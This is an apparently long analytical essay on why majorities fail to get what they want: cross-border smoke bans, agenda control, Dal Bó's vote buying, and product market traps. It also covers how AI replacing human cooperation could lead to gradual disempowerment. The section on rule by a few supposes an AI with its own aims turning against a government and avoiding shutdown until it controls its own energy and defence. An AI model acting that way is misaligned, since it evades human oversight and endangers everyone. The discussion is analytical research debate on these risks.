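The example of the owner and her 100 in profit leaves out that she could take the money to a country without the tax. Smoke can also cross a border, so a ban can fail even if nobody in the village owns a factory.

Suppose a river divides the 100 households into two towns of 50, and each town can ban only its own stoves. The table shows what each household in a town ends up with.

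| | Other town keeps its stoves | Other town bans stoves |
|---|---|---|
| Own town keeps its stoves | −1.95 | 0.55 |
| Own town bans stoves | −2.50 | 0 |

If the other town keeps its stoves, banning them at home means giving up a benefit of 3 and still breathing the smoke from 50 stoves. If the other town bans them, households at home can keep their own stoves and breathe cleaner air. Either way, each household is better off if its own town has no ban. Both towns would therefore reject a ban in fair referendums, although all 100 households would vote for a ban covering both towns.

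The result depends on the size of the group that acts. A town that contained 62 of the 100 households would gain by acting alone, since the smoke from the other 38 stoves costs each household only 1.90. A large country that suffers most of the harm from its own industry may therefore be able to ban something that a small country would lose by banning alone.

Competition for investment can also prevent a majority from getting the policy it wants. Voters in two countries might both want to tax company profits at 30%, but each government may fear that companies will leave if its neighbour charges 20%. The strength of this pressure depends partly on earlier political decisions. Farrell and Newman argue in *Structuring Power* that companies' options for moving elsewhere result from struggles between groups with different interests and political opportunities, and are not fixed or an automatic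 consequence of globalisation. Governments can act together to narrow those options. In 2021, more than 130 agreed in principle on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies.

None of this applies to a change whose causes and effects stay within one country. A government that wants shops to keep accepting cash doesn't need its neighbours to do the same. Where the effects cross a border, it can be hard to say who the change has been imposed on. Neither town's majority tried and failed to ban stoves, so by the definition used here the smoke isn't imposed on either of them. It could only be imposed on the 100 households as a group, and they have no joint assembly that could try to pass a ban.

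### The order of votes

A joint assembly can still end up with a policy that none of its members wants. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cara decide policy by majority vote, starting with a policy worth 10 to each of them. A chairwoman puts three proposals to them in turn, and each one replaces the existing policy if at least two of them prefer it.

| Policy | Ada | Ben | Cara | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
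| Starting policy | 10 | 10 | 10 | |
| First proposal | 11 | 11 | 4 | Ada and Ben |
| Second proposal | 12 | 5 | 5 | Ada and Cara |
| Third proposal | 4 | 6 | 6 | Ben and Cara |

Every proposal wins by two votes to one. Each person is on the winning side twice and gains both times, yet all three end up worse off than when they began.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that this possibility is very general. His theorem treats policies as points on a map, where one direction might be the tax rate and the other defence's share of the budget. In the simplest version, each voter has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. When there is only one issue, a majority prefers the middle voter's favourite to any alternative, and voting can settle there. With two or more issues, there is almost never an unbeatable policy. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models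 and some implications for agenda control* (1976), McKelvey showed that a series of majority votes can then lead from any policy to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he extended the result to much more general preferences and pointed out that a suitable agenda can lead even to policies that everyone likes less than some alternative.

In theory, someone who controls the agenda can get almost any result she wants from a series of honest votes. But she can do this only under certain conditions, which Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. She must know what everyone wants and be free to offer as many proposals as she likes, however different from one another. The voters must choose whichever of two policies they prefer at that moment, even by a tiny amount, without considering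 what she will propose next.

If Ada, Ben and Cara know all three proposals in advance and think ahead, they avoid ending up with a policy that is worse for everyone. Ada can see that the second proposal, though worth 12 to her, would lose to the third and leave her with 4. She therefore votes with Ben to keep the first proposal, which then beats the third. Ada and Ben end up with 11 each, and Cara, whom they can still outvote, gets 4.

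Holding the vote on the existing policy last, as parliaments in the British and American tradition normally do, would also help. The winner of the earlier rounds must then beat the existing policy, and the third proposal would lose that vote by three to nothing. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered another restriction, in which voters decide one issue at a time. If they settle the tax rate separately from defence, each vote has a middle voter again, and the chairwoman can no longer trade one issue against the other.

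Even without such rules, the spread of opinion limits how far she can go. Feld and his co-authors measure this with a circle called the *yolk*. They draw every line on the map that has no more than half the voters' favourite points on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches all of these lines. It marks roughly the centre of opinion, and its size shows how far the voters are from having a policy that no other can beat. When the yolk is small, the agenda setter can still move policy away from the centre, but only through a long series of proposals that swing from one side of the map to the other. Moving policy towards the centre is much easier. They conclude that plausible agendas will probably end near the middle.

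These protections are weaker over decades than within a single debate. Nobody announces thirty years of legislation in advance, so voters can't reason backwards from the last proposal. Each new law also becomes the existing policy that the next proposal has to beat, and the policy of thirty years ago isn't an option in the final vote unless someone proposes it again. In these respects, a society that changes through a long series of individually popular reforms is closer to McKelvey's assumptions than a parliament considering one bill is.

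No one person controls a democracy's agenda for thirty years, though. An opposition party could propose going back to the starting policy, and Ada, Ben and Cara would all vote for it. They would stay at 4, 6 and 6 only if someone could block that proposal or if going back had become too expensive. McKelvey's theorem shows that majority votes can lead to a result everyone dislikes, but not how often they do or how long such a result would last once people could propose alternatives.

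### Paying for the deciding vote

An outsider who doesn't control the agenda may be able to buy the result instead, sometimes for almost nothing. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed how, using three neighbours who jointly own a green space that a developer wants to buy cheaply and cover with houses. Suppose each neighbour would lose the equivalent of £10,000, and the sale goes ahead if two of them vote yes. Ordinarily, all three would vote no.

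Before the vote, the developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus £10,000 if his yes vote is the deciding one. The table shows what a neighbour gains or loses.

| How the other two vote | If he votes yes | If he votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | Gains 1p | 0 |
| One yes, one no | Loses £10,000, receives £10,000 and 1p | 0 |
| Both yes | Loses £10,000, receives 1p | Loses £10,000 |

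In every row he is a penny better off voting yes, so all three neighbours vote yes. Any two yes votes would have been enough, so no single vote was decisive. The developer keeps her promises and pays three pence for a decision that costs the neighbours £30,000. If one person had owned the land, the developer would have had to pay him for his entire loss.

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) proves that the method works for a committee of any size and any voting rule short of unanimity. Discussion doesn't protect the neighbours, because each of them gains a penny by breaking a promise to vote no. They need an enforceable agreement, such as a contract that fines anyone who votes yes. Dal Bó suggests that political parties may play this role for legislators, since party discipline makes their promises to one another more credible.

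The developer has to see how each person voted to know whose vote was decisive. With a secret ballot, she can pay only according to the overall result. She would have to promise two neighbours slightly more than £10,000 each if the sale went ahead, which would raise her cost from three pence to just over £20,000. In a national referendum on a change that would cost each of 30 million voters £100, buying the result this way would cost more than £1.5 billion. An outsider who stood to gain more than that could still profit, even though the voters would lose £3 billion from the change.

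Even with a secret ballot, a briber could make payments depend on each side's share of the vote, which is public after the election. Dal Bó found that complicated offers of this kind could in principle bring the cost of bribery back down to almost nothing. But they would work only if every voter knew what the others had been promised, so the briber would probably have to advertise the offers in the mass media.

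Legislators usually vote in public, so a briber can check how they voted, but so can their constituents. Suppose a yes vote would damage each legislator's chances of re-election by an amount worth £6,000 to him, whether or not his vote was decisive. The developer would then have to pay all three legislators for that loss, about £18,000 in total. This protection depends on constituents following the votes and understanding the issue. It also fails if the briber can compensate the constituents. For example, a government that wants a bill passed could promise a new bridge to any district whose representative provides the deciding vote.

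Dal Bó offers his model as one explanation for why interest groups sometimes obtain favours worth far more than they spend on influence. He cites American data in which the benefits to certain groups averaged around 10,000 times their political spending. But politicians may also grant favours cheaply because they already agree with the policy, or because hardly anyone is watching. Dal Bó's basic model has only one briber, and a rival with money to spend would usually raise the price. When rivals are possible, a briber can still influence the vote for free only if entering the contest costs a rival something.

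Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, reached a similar conclusion using a later model with simpler bribes. They found that the cheapest strategy is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority of members. Each accepts because he expects the proposal to pass anyway. In their model, transparent voting and larger committees make buying the vote cheaper, while stricter majority requirements and varied preferences among members make it more expensive.

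A lobby could also combine bribery with control of the agenda. In an earlier version of his work, Dal Bó (2000) notes that a lobby able to rig every round of a series of votes could move policy to an extreme. A lobby that had to persuade a single politician would usually stop sooner, because each step further from the politician's own views would cost more. Both models show that a majority can vote for something all of its members oppose, but neither measures how often real legislatures or electorates have done so.

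### What prices do well

Many people are glad to leave a great deal to markets, and the economist Friedrich Hayek explained why in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that no planner could collect it in time. In his example, a source of tin fails, the price rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it. Most of them never learn why the price rose, and they don't need to. An assembly that tried to ration tin by majority vote would have to find out who could most easily do without it, and then do the same for every other material.

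Defenders of markets also argue that buyers steer production every day. Ludwig von Mises, Hayek's older colleague, compared each penny a customer spends to a ballot. Elections are rare and bundle many policies together, while a shopper can reject one brand of soap today and another tomorrow. Companies that make things nobody wants lose money quickly. Buyers can also get different things at the same time, whereas a town that chose its residents' shoes by majority vote would give most of them the wrong size.

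Hanson makes a related case for caution about government. Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on coercion and feedback* quotes him as saying that he most values a process that learns and adapts. Dissatisfied voters can in principle elect reformers, but their attention is limited, and turning a vote into a lasting improvement takes a long chain of decisions. He concedes that markets also adapt badly, especially when customers buy things mainly to signal their wealth, loyalty or conformity. He judges from experience that government failures have been worse, but gives no figures for this in the passage.

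Some of Lindblom's critics go further and dispute that majority control would be an improvement. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023) reproduces Robert Hessen's objection that if every decision becomes political, a person is no freer under a majority of voters than under a dictator. That is a good reason not to vote on personal choices, such as which shoes people wear. It applies less well to the stoves, because every household would vote for the ban, and each already has to live with what its neighbours burn.

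The price of a stove reflects the cost of its iron and labour, but not the 4.95 of harm that each stove does to the other 99 households, since they aren't parties to the sale. A household can refuse to buy a stove, but it can't buy clean air. Hanson accepts the usual economic analysis of such cases, and favours intervention where the market's failure is large compared with the expected failures of government.

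A tax of 4.95 on each stove would add the missing cost to the price. Households that value a stove at 3 would stop buying them. Someone with a particular need who valued one at 6 could still buy it and pay the tax, which the village could use to compensate his neighbours. This would be better than a ban, which would stop him too. But the villagers would need a political decision to introduce the tax, so a factory owner who threatens to close, a town across the river that refuses to join, or a chairwoman who keeps the proposal off the agenda could block it just as they could block a ban.

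## What AI could change by replacing people's cooperation

People who can't get what they want by voting can still refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, troops backing Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, seized the government quarter of Berlin. The army's leaders would not send other troops against them, and the elected ministers fled. But a general strike stopped the trains and left much of the city without water, gas or electricity. Senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and he gave up within a week.

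Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, argued that every ruler depends on such cooperation. The governed always have more force than those who govern them, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true even of tyrants. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to win over his own guards. Fear could not replace their support, because one man can physically overpower very few people, and others fear him only because they expect someone to obey him.

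Hume assumed that whoever carried out an order would be a person with opinions. If machines could do the work that the Berlin strikers and officials refused to do, a ruler might not have to convince anyone.

### What people can withhold

A majority can withhold work, taxes, spending, military service and administration. AI might replace some of these much more easily than others.

If AI systems and robots had run Berlin's railways and power stations, the strikers would have lost their wages and done Kapp little harm. But if machines did only 95% of the work on a railway and a few hundred signal engineers did the rest, those engineers could still stop every train. They would have more bargaining power than before, but most people would have less, and the engineers might not want the same things as everyone else.

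Taxpayers can refuse to pay, hide their income or earn less. None of this would trouble a government that got most of its money from a few highly profitable AI companies. It would have to please those companies instead, and they could threaten to stop investing, as business owners can in Lindblom's argument.

AI can't replace customers in quite the same way. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*), so most companies have to sell things that people want. But companies can also sell to one another and to governments. If most income went to firms that spent it on data centres and weapons, a consumer boycott would matter much less.

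Hume's argument relies most heavily on soldiers and police, who can refuse to shoot. Autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people who have to agree, and surveillance software might identify the organisers of a protest before it began. A ruler would still need people to build and repair the weapons, but a few hundred willing technicians are easier to find than a willing army.

Officials can delay an order, leak it or resign. Software that assesses taxes, pays pensions and drafts regulations won't do any of these things unless someone has designed it to refuse.

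Withholding cooperation is a collective action problem, so majorities have rarely used this power fully. The power can matter even when nobody uses it, because a government that expects a strike may drop the policy that would cause one. If AI removed the threat, the government could go ahead with the policy, and there might be no strike or protest to show that the public had lost anything.

### Losing influence by degrees

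People could lose this power without anyone planning to take it. Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over their roles in each.

The paper distinguishes two ways in which people keep these systems working for them. *Explicit control* is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. *Implicit control* comes from the systems' need for people. For example, a government that depends on skilled workers for its tax revenue has a reason to run good schools even if voters take little interest in them. If AI did the skilled work, the government would lose that reason, and the schools would depend only on votes.

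The argument has six steps, and some have much better support than others.

| Claim | Kind of support |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this. | Observation, though only a rough one. People disagree about how well these systems do. |
| People keep them that way through explicit and implicit control. | Observation for explicit control. Inference for implicit control, because no society has ever run without people. |
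| If the systems need people less, people will have less influence over them. | Conjecture. States that live on oil offer the nearest test. |
| Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue them more effectively. | Conjecture, with early signs such as recommendation software that makes online content more addictive. |
| Losing influence over one system makes it easier to lose influence over the others. | Observation in particular cases, such as the tobacco industry's campaigns to shape both laws and attitudes. Conjecture about how AI would affect this. |
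| People end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and may not survive. | Conjecture, and the step furthest from present evidence. |

Competition drives the process. A company that has a manager approve every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide at once. Countries face similar pressure from economic and military rivals. A country that limits AI alone gives up the benefits and may still suffer harm from AI used elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps. The early stages might not alarm anyone, because in their simplified model wages grow during the first period of automation and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

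If AI took people's wages, the state could try to correct the economy's failure by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens who used to fund the government would now depend on it for food and rent, so they would have little to bargain with if it later cut the payments or attached conditions to them. The companies would also have a reason to spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising against the tax. If they succeeded, they would have even more money for the next campaign.

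Culture has also depended on people's cooperation, because ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruins its followers therefore tends to die out, which has roughly limited how much harm an ideology can do. If AI systems produced and passed on most stories, news and arguments, a harmful idea could keep spreading however badly it affected people. A majority might eventually come to believe that AI should make more decisions, and vote for that. Such a change would not be imposed in the sense used here, since most people would support it. But their support would raise the same doubts as in any other case where a change leads people to approve of it.

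People may be richer than today while having less and less say in how the economy and the state are run. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get necessities, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Many citizens might accept relative disempowerment, at least until it began to turn into absolute disempowerment.

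### Rule by a few people or by AI

A small group could also replace people's cooperation deliberately. Suppose a president controls AI systems that run the ministries and a force of armed drones that obey only him. He cancels an election. Most citizens oppose him, and they march and strike for months, but the drones still follow his orders and the ministries keep running. This would clearly be imposed change, because the public would have used every means open to it and failed.

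To reach that point, the president would first need engineers to build weapons that answered to him personally, and legislators and generals to let him acquire them. If the designers had built the drones to refuse illegal orders, he might be worse off than Kapp, because he couldn't bribe or frighten the drones. Separate forces with separate AI systems could also block one another. The public's cooperation therefore matters most while people are still deciding who will control such systems and what orders the systems will refuse.

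In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson (2025) finds this kind of seizure of power more worrying than the gradual process because it would concentrate power more extremely. It could also happen too quickly for anyone to respond once the danger was obvious.

An AI system with aims of its own might not obey the president either. Hume's other example of a ruler who needed his guards was the sultan of Egypt, whose mamluk soldiers had begun as slaves. In 1250, mamluks killed the sultan and took power. A government that had handed its army, power grid and administration to an AI would depend on it much as the sultan depended on the mamluks. If the AI turned against the government, the president would lose along with everyone else, and the majority would have no powerful human ally.

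To succeed, such a system would have to avoid being switched off until it could control its own energy supply, repairs and defence without people. Gradual disempowerment could make this easier, because companies and governments would already have handed over much of that control for their own reasons. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI sought power.

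### States that live on oil

If governments serve their citizens partly because they need them, a government that needs its citizens less should serve them less. Political scientists have looked for this pattern in *rentier states*, which get much of their revenue from abroad, usually by selling oil, and so can tax their citizens lightly.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. It scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured reliance on oil as the value of fuel exports divided by GDP. Countries that relied more on oil tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and the country's democracy score five years earlier. The model implies that a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose about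 1.5 points because of it. An increase in oil reliance of one standard deviation (a measure of how much countries differ) went with a fall of 0.49 points over five years.

Exports of other minerals were similarly associated with less democracy, but exports of food and other farm products were not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and usually brings governments less revenue than mining.

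Ross then tested possible reasons for the effect. Governments that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, as the theory predicts. But allowing for those taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Allowing for military spending, his measure of repression, reduced the effect of oil by 6%. So most of the effect must have worked in some other way, or through kinds of taxation and repression that these figures measured badly.

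Ross also reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built a 2011 study around that comparison. Saudi Arabia shows why it matters. It has a lot of oil and little democracy, but it was already a monarchy when prospectors found the oil, so oil can't have made it one. Using records going back as far as 1800, Haber and Menaldo tested whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency, and in many of their tests greater reliance went with more democracy. Oil might still have kept Saudi Arabia from becoming democratic when other countries did, so they also compared producers with other countries in the same region, and again found no harmful effect.

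Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that such long records combine two different periods. Before the 1970s, foreign companies controlled much of the world's oil and kept a large part of the profits. Many governments then nationalised the industry and took the money. Andersen and Ross argued that Haber and Menaldo's own data show oil holding back democracy after this change, though not before it. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on whether the government receives the money, which strengthens the comparison with AI. But they proposed the dividing line in response to results already published, which makes it less convincing than if they had predicted it beforehand.

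Kristopher Ramsay used a different method in 2011. When a natural disaster interrupts oil production in one country, exporters elsewhere get a higher price for reasons unrelated to their own politics. He used these price changes to estimate the effect of extra oil revenue, and also found that it reduced democracy.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning showed that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their peers, and that dictatorships there were more likely to democratise if they had oil. Dunning's explanation is that oil money lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, who then have less reason to fear elections. AI profits could conceivably have the same effect, unless the rich own the AI.

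Oil states are only a partial test of what AI might do. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but it can't replace soldiers, police or clerks, so every oil state still needs many people to obey orders. If AI replaced those people too, the effect could be larger than any found in these studies.

But many oil states had never been democracies, whereas AI is arriving in countries with long-established parliaments, courts and parties. Ross found that oil harmed democracy less in richer countries. His model predicts that discovering oil that brings in $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Norway's fuel exports were worth 13% of its economy in 1995, and it remained a democracy.

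The oil studies therefore give some support to the claim that governments become less accountable when they need their citizens less, mainly in poorer countries and since the 1970s. They are weak evidence that the same would happen in a rich democracy. And they measure how democratic a country's institutions are, not whether its policies follow what most people want.

### Could people keep their influence?

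Davidson doubts that all humans would lose power if AI systems were *aligned*, meaning roughly that they did what the people they served wanted. He guesses that this outcome is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. Even if he is right, a few hundred officials and company owners might keep control of AI while everyone else lost the means to resist them.

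Aligned AI might also help the majority. An unemployed worker could have an AI adviser that read every bill and explained how it would affect him. Citizens could use AI to find out how many others opposed a policy without exposing anyone, which would remove the ignorance that kept Hume's usurper safe. Davidson expects leaders to get truthful warnings too, and doubts that they would keep competing with one another if they knew they would lose their own power as a result.

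In a reply under Davidson's post, Kulveit asked whom these systems would be aligned with. A government's AI might serve the state as an institution, with officials doing little more than approving its decisions. Or it might serve the president personally, which would give him the powers of a dictator. In either case, it might not serve the citizens. Another of the paper's co-authors thought that a well-informed leader might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards.

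Good advice also doesn't restore lost bargaining power. If a government no longer needs a striker's work, an adviser that tells him exactly what the government is doing won't change that. The adviser would be most useful to people who still had votes, property or jobs that mattered.

Davidson also argues that societies could deal with these problems as they appear, because a gradual process gives people time to learn and they will understand it better once it has begun. This is a good reason not to write detailed rules now for an economy that nobody has seen. But waiting is safe only if people can still act later. In the village with the wood stoves, all the households voted against a ban once they had thrown out their old heating. A country that had stopped training administrators and let AI run its ministries would also find it expensive to go back, and its citizens might have less power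 to insist on it.

People could decide in advance what to watch. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. A government could also test whether an agency can still do its job for a week with its AI switched off. Some losses may be harder to notice. If Hila's 2026 model of delegation to AI is right, people could lose the shared standards of knowledge they would need to recognise the other losses.

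Majorities already fail to get many things they want. Investors can frighten governments, and legislators can vote for policies that leave everyone worse off. But until now, even a government that ignored its people on most issues has needed many of them to be alive and working. This has given people some protection, and they would have less if they were not needed at all. A commenter on Davidson's post observed that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their citizens. The Khmer Rouge was one exception. It caused the deaths of roughly a fifth to a quarter of Cambodia's people in less than four years, although it depended on their labour.

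People might also keep power through what they own and how they vote. Davidson points out that even if wages disappeared, the profits from AI would by default go to human owners, and governments could tax them. Suppose a village has ten households that each earn 6 from work, and one of them makes another 40 from owning all the businesses. AI then doubles the village's income from 100 to 200, all of which goes to the owner. A 27% tax would give each of the other nine households 6 again. The owner would keep 146, more than three times the 46 he had before.

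The village can easily afford the tax, but the nine households might not be able to keep it in place. They could once have stopped the businesses by going on strike, but a strike would now cost the owner nothing, so they depend on their votes and on officials who will enforce the result. If the payments stopped, they could not go back to earning wages.

Davidson suggests that the state could use taxes on AI to give everyone capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. The nine households would then own property and would not need a new vote for each payment. This seems safer than an annual benefit, though the state would still have to protect their property. Kulveit made a similar point about ownership in general, and added that people can keep a formal right after losing control of what is done in their name. In Britain, for example, officials still collect taxes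 for His Majesty, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objected that British kings lost their power through rebellions and the threat of more, beginning with Charles I, whom Parliament's side beheaded in 1649, which would make this closer to a seizure of power than to a gradual loss.

Hume gives some support to both sides. He thought a government could last for ages even if the people who owned much of the property had no share in power, because the public becomes attached to its established constitution. By the same reasoning, voters might keep control of a government long after they had lost their economic importance. But he also thought a wealthy group with even a small constitutional share of power could gradually extend it, as the House of Commons had done. Companies in many democracies can already lobby and pay for political campaigns, so the owners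 of AI would start with some political influence.

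## Controlled experiments on unwanted products and AI persuasion

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether people use products they would rather nobody had. The economists asked American college students how much money they would want for giving up TikTok for four weeks. Users wanted an average of $55 to quit alone, but would have paid an average of $24 to have every participating student at their university quit, including themselves.

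A student can sensibly give both answers, even though they look contradictory. If she quits alone, she misses the jokes and plans her friends keep sharing, but if they all quit too, she has much less to miss. The researchers call her situation a *product market trap*.

### Quitting alone and quitting together

Let *X* be the share of other people who use a product, and *p* its price. A person gets utility *u*(1, *X*) from using the product and *u*(0, *X*) from going without it. Economists usually assume that a product has no effect on people who don't use it, so that *u*(0, *X*) is always zero. Bursztyn and his co-authors assume only that it is zero when nobody else uses the product, so that *u*(0, 0) = 0.

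*Individual surplus* is what a user would lose by quitting alone:

*u*(1, *X*) − *p* − *u*(0, *X*)

*Product market surplus* is what she would lose if the product disappeared for everyone:

*u*(1, *X*) − *p*

Someone is in a trap when the first amount is positive and the second is negative. She is right to use the product and would also be right to vote to remove it.

Subtracting individual surplus from product market surplus gives *u*(0, *X*), the value of being the one person left out, because TikTok is free and *p* is therefore zero. The average user's product market surplus was −$24, so she valued using TikTok on a campus full of TikTok users at $24 less than being on a campus without it. Her individual surplus was $55, so *u*(0, *X*) is −24 − 55 = −$79. She stays on TikTok because she loses $24 by using it but would lose $79 by quitting alone.

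A household breathes its neighbours' smoke whether or not it buys a stove, so a stove seller gains nothing from making the smoke thicker. In a product market trap, however, a company can win customers by making life worse for people who don't buy its product. Bursztyn and his co-authors mention the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue ones, so a teenager without an iPhone stands out in group chats.

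### What the students chose

The researchers designed the questions so that it was in students' interest to answer honestly. They said that they would pick one student at random from each university and that a computer would generate an offer. If the offer was above the lowest amount she had said she would accept, she would deactivate her account and receive the money. Suppose her true minimum was $50. If she said $80, she would miss an offer of $60 that she would have gladly taken, and if she said $30, she might have to deactivate her account for $40.

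For the collective question, one student would decide for all the participants at her university. She first chose between everyone quitting and everyone staying. If she wanted everyone to quit, the researchers offered her a random amount between $20 and $200 to keep things as they were. They raised the offer if she turned it down and lowered it if she took it, until they had narrowed her price to a range of $20. A student who turned down $20 but would have taken $40 counted as willing to give up $30. The researchers promised to pay the other students the amounts they had asked for, so that she would not worry about making them worse off.

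They asked other students the same questions about Instagram and about navigation apps such as Google Maps. The table gives the average answers from people who used each product. A negative number means that users would have paid to make it happen.

| Payment wanted for a four-week break | TikTok | Instagram | Navigation apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user quits alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| The user quits after researchers have offered the others money to quit | $39 | $37 | $41 |
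| Everyone taking part quits | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |

These figures come from the November 2024 version of the paper. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives the same TikTok amounts in its summary of the version that the *American Economic Review* published in December 2025.

The collective break never took place because the researchers did not recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. They concede that presenting it as likely came close to deceiving the participants. In the Instagram experiment, students gave it a 45% chance on average, and those who thought it more likely were no less keen for everyone to quit. Still, turning down money that a researcher might offer is easier than spending one's own.

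The study included navigation apps to test whether students would pay to get rid of any popular app. They wouldn't, since the average user wanted to be paid $17 to accept everyone losing the apps. But this was still $32 less than the average user wanted for quitting alone. Few people can feel left out because their friends use Google Maps, so the difference may have other causes, such as some students' dislike of large technology companies or of other people looking at their phones.

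If the same $32 applied to TikTok, removing it would raise the average product market surplus from −$24 to $8. Being left out would still cost a user $47, but she would be slightly glad that TikTok existed. This weakens the claim that fear of being left out explains the whole result. It matters less for the question of consent, which depends on whether a student wants TikTok gone, even if her reason is that she is tired of watching her friends scroll.

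### Did most users want the apps gone?

Among TikTok users, 60% preferred that everyone on their campus quit the app for four weeks, and 33% said they would rather live in a world without it. Among Instagram users, the figures were 46% and 57%. A majority of each app's users therefore opposed it on only one of the two questions.

The two questions differ in substance as well as wording. In a world without TikTok, the app would be gone permanently, including for friends in other cities, and no money depended on the answer to that question. But anyone who claims that most users oppose one of these apps still has to explain why the other question gave a different result.

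The sample also makes the apps look less popular than they are. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, which meant giving the researchers their account names and sending screenshots of their phone use. People who love an app are presumably less willing to risk losing it. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who agreed preferred a world without the app, compared with 39% of those who refused. Weighting these two groups by their size gives about 47%, just short of a majority. About seven in ten of the users who remained were women, and all the participants were students, so the results provide little evidence about older people or people who never went to college.

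A vote would also include people who don't use the product. Among students who did not use TikTok, 83% would have paid to get the others off it. Across users and non-users, the average student would have paid $43. Most students on a campus could therefore want an app removed even if most of its users wanted to keep it.

The researchers asked users who preferred a world without the app why they still used it. On Instagram, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out or something similar. On TikTok, 40% did, but 33% described an addiction and 31% said they found it entertaining. Addiction is a different problem from a trap, in which people stay because others do. When students ranked three outcomes, a third of TikTok users put quitting alone ahead of everyone quitting and nobody quitting. They could have quit alone for free at any time, so their friends' use of TikTok is a poor explanation for why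 they hadn't.

Students who really are in a trap might not escape it just by agreeing to quit together. Users still wanted $39 to leave TikTok when the other participants had also received an offer to quit, so each student would be tempted to come back once her friends had left. Some may also enjoy being among the few who still know what is going on. A pledge that students could drop at any time would probably collapse, so they would need a rule that kept everyone off the app, as the villagers would need a ban on stoves.

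Despite its limits, the experiment is good evidence against treating use as approval. In this sample, 92% of TikTok users wanted money before they would quit alone, which a company could present as proof that they valued the product. Yet more than half of them preferred a campus without it. But a change that people dislike does not count as imposed unless they have tried and failed to stop it.

### Buying AI for a child and wanting schools to ban it

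Three of the same economists later looked for this pattern in the use of AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with parents of teenagers. In the main one, 993 American parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month subscription, worth $60, to a leading AI model that their child could use for schoolwork. They answered for four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in a hundred would receive either the subscription or money, depending on their answer for the case closest to the actual share.

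The amount rose by $1.83 for every 10 percentage points of use by other teenagers. A rise in use from 20% to 80% therefore added about $11, or more than 60%.

Before answering, all the parents read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they use it. A randomly chosen half also read about an experiment in which students who had studied with an AI chatbot scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning once they no longer had it. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to children's skills, but they offered about as much for the subscription as the other parents, and their offers rose just as steeply with other teenagers' use.

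Reading about the harm did change parents' view of the rules. Of those who had read only about the benefits, 44% said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 57% of those who had also read about the harm.

A parent can buy a product for a child and want schools to ban it without being a hypocrite. Suppose a college admits the best 20 of its 100 applicants. If one applicant uses AI to improve her coursework, she may take somebody else's place. If all 100 use it and improve equally, the same 20 get in as before, and all of them may have learned less. A parent who believes this has equally good reason to support a ban and to pay for an AI subscription until there is a ban.

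Parents might also have offered more because they assumed that a product most teenagers used must be good. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment in which they told parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. Both figures came from earlier surveys. Parents who heard the higher figure did not rate AI as significantly better and were no less likely to want a ban. This makes that explanation less likely, although an experiment with 674 people could miss a small effect.

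The parents' own explanations give more modest support. Among those who wanted a ban but let their child use AI, about 20% mentioned that children without it would fall behind. This was the most common type of answer, but a large majority gave other reasons. When the researchers asked parents directly whether they thought AI would help their child now but worried about its long-term effects, 78% agreed. Acquiescence bias may have inflated that figure.

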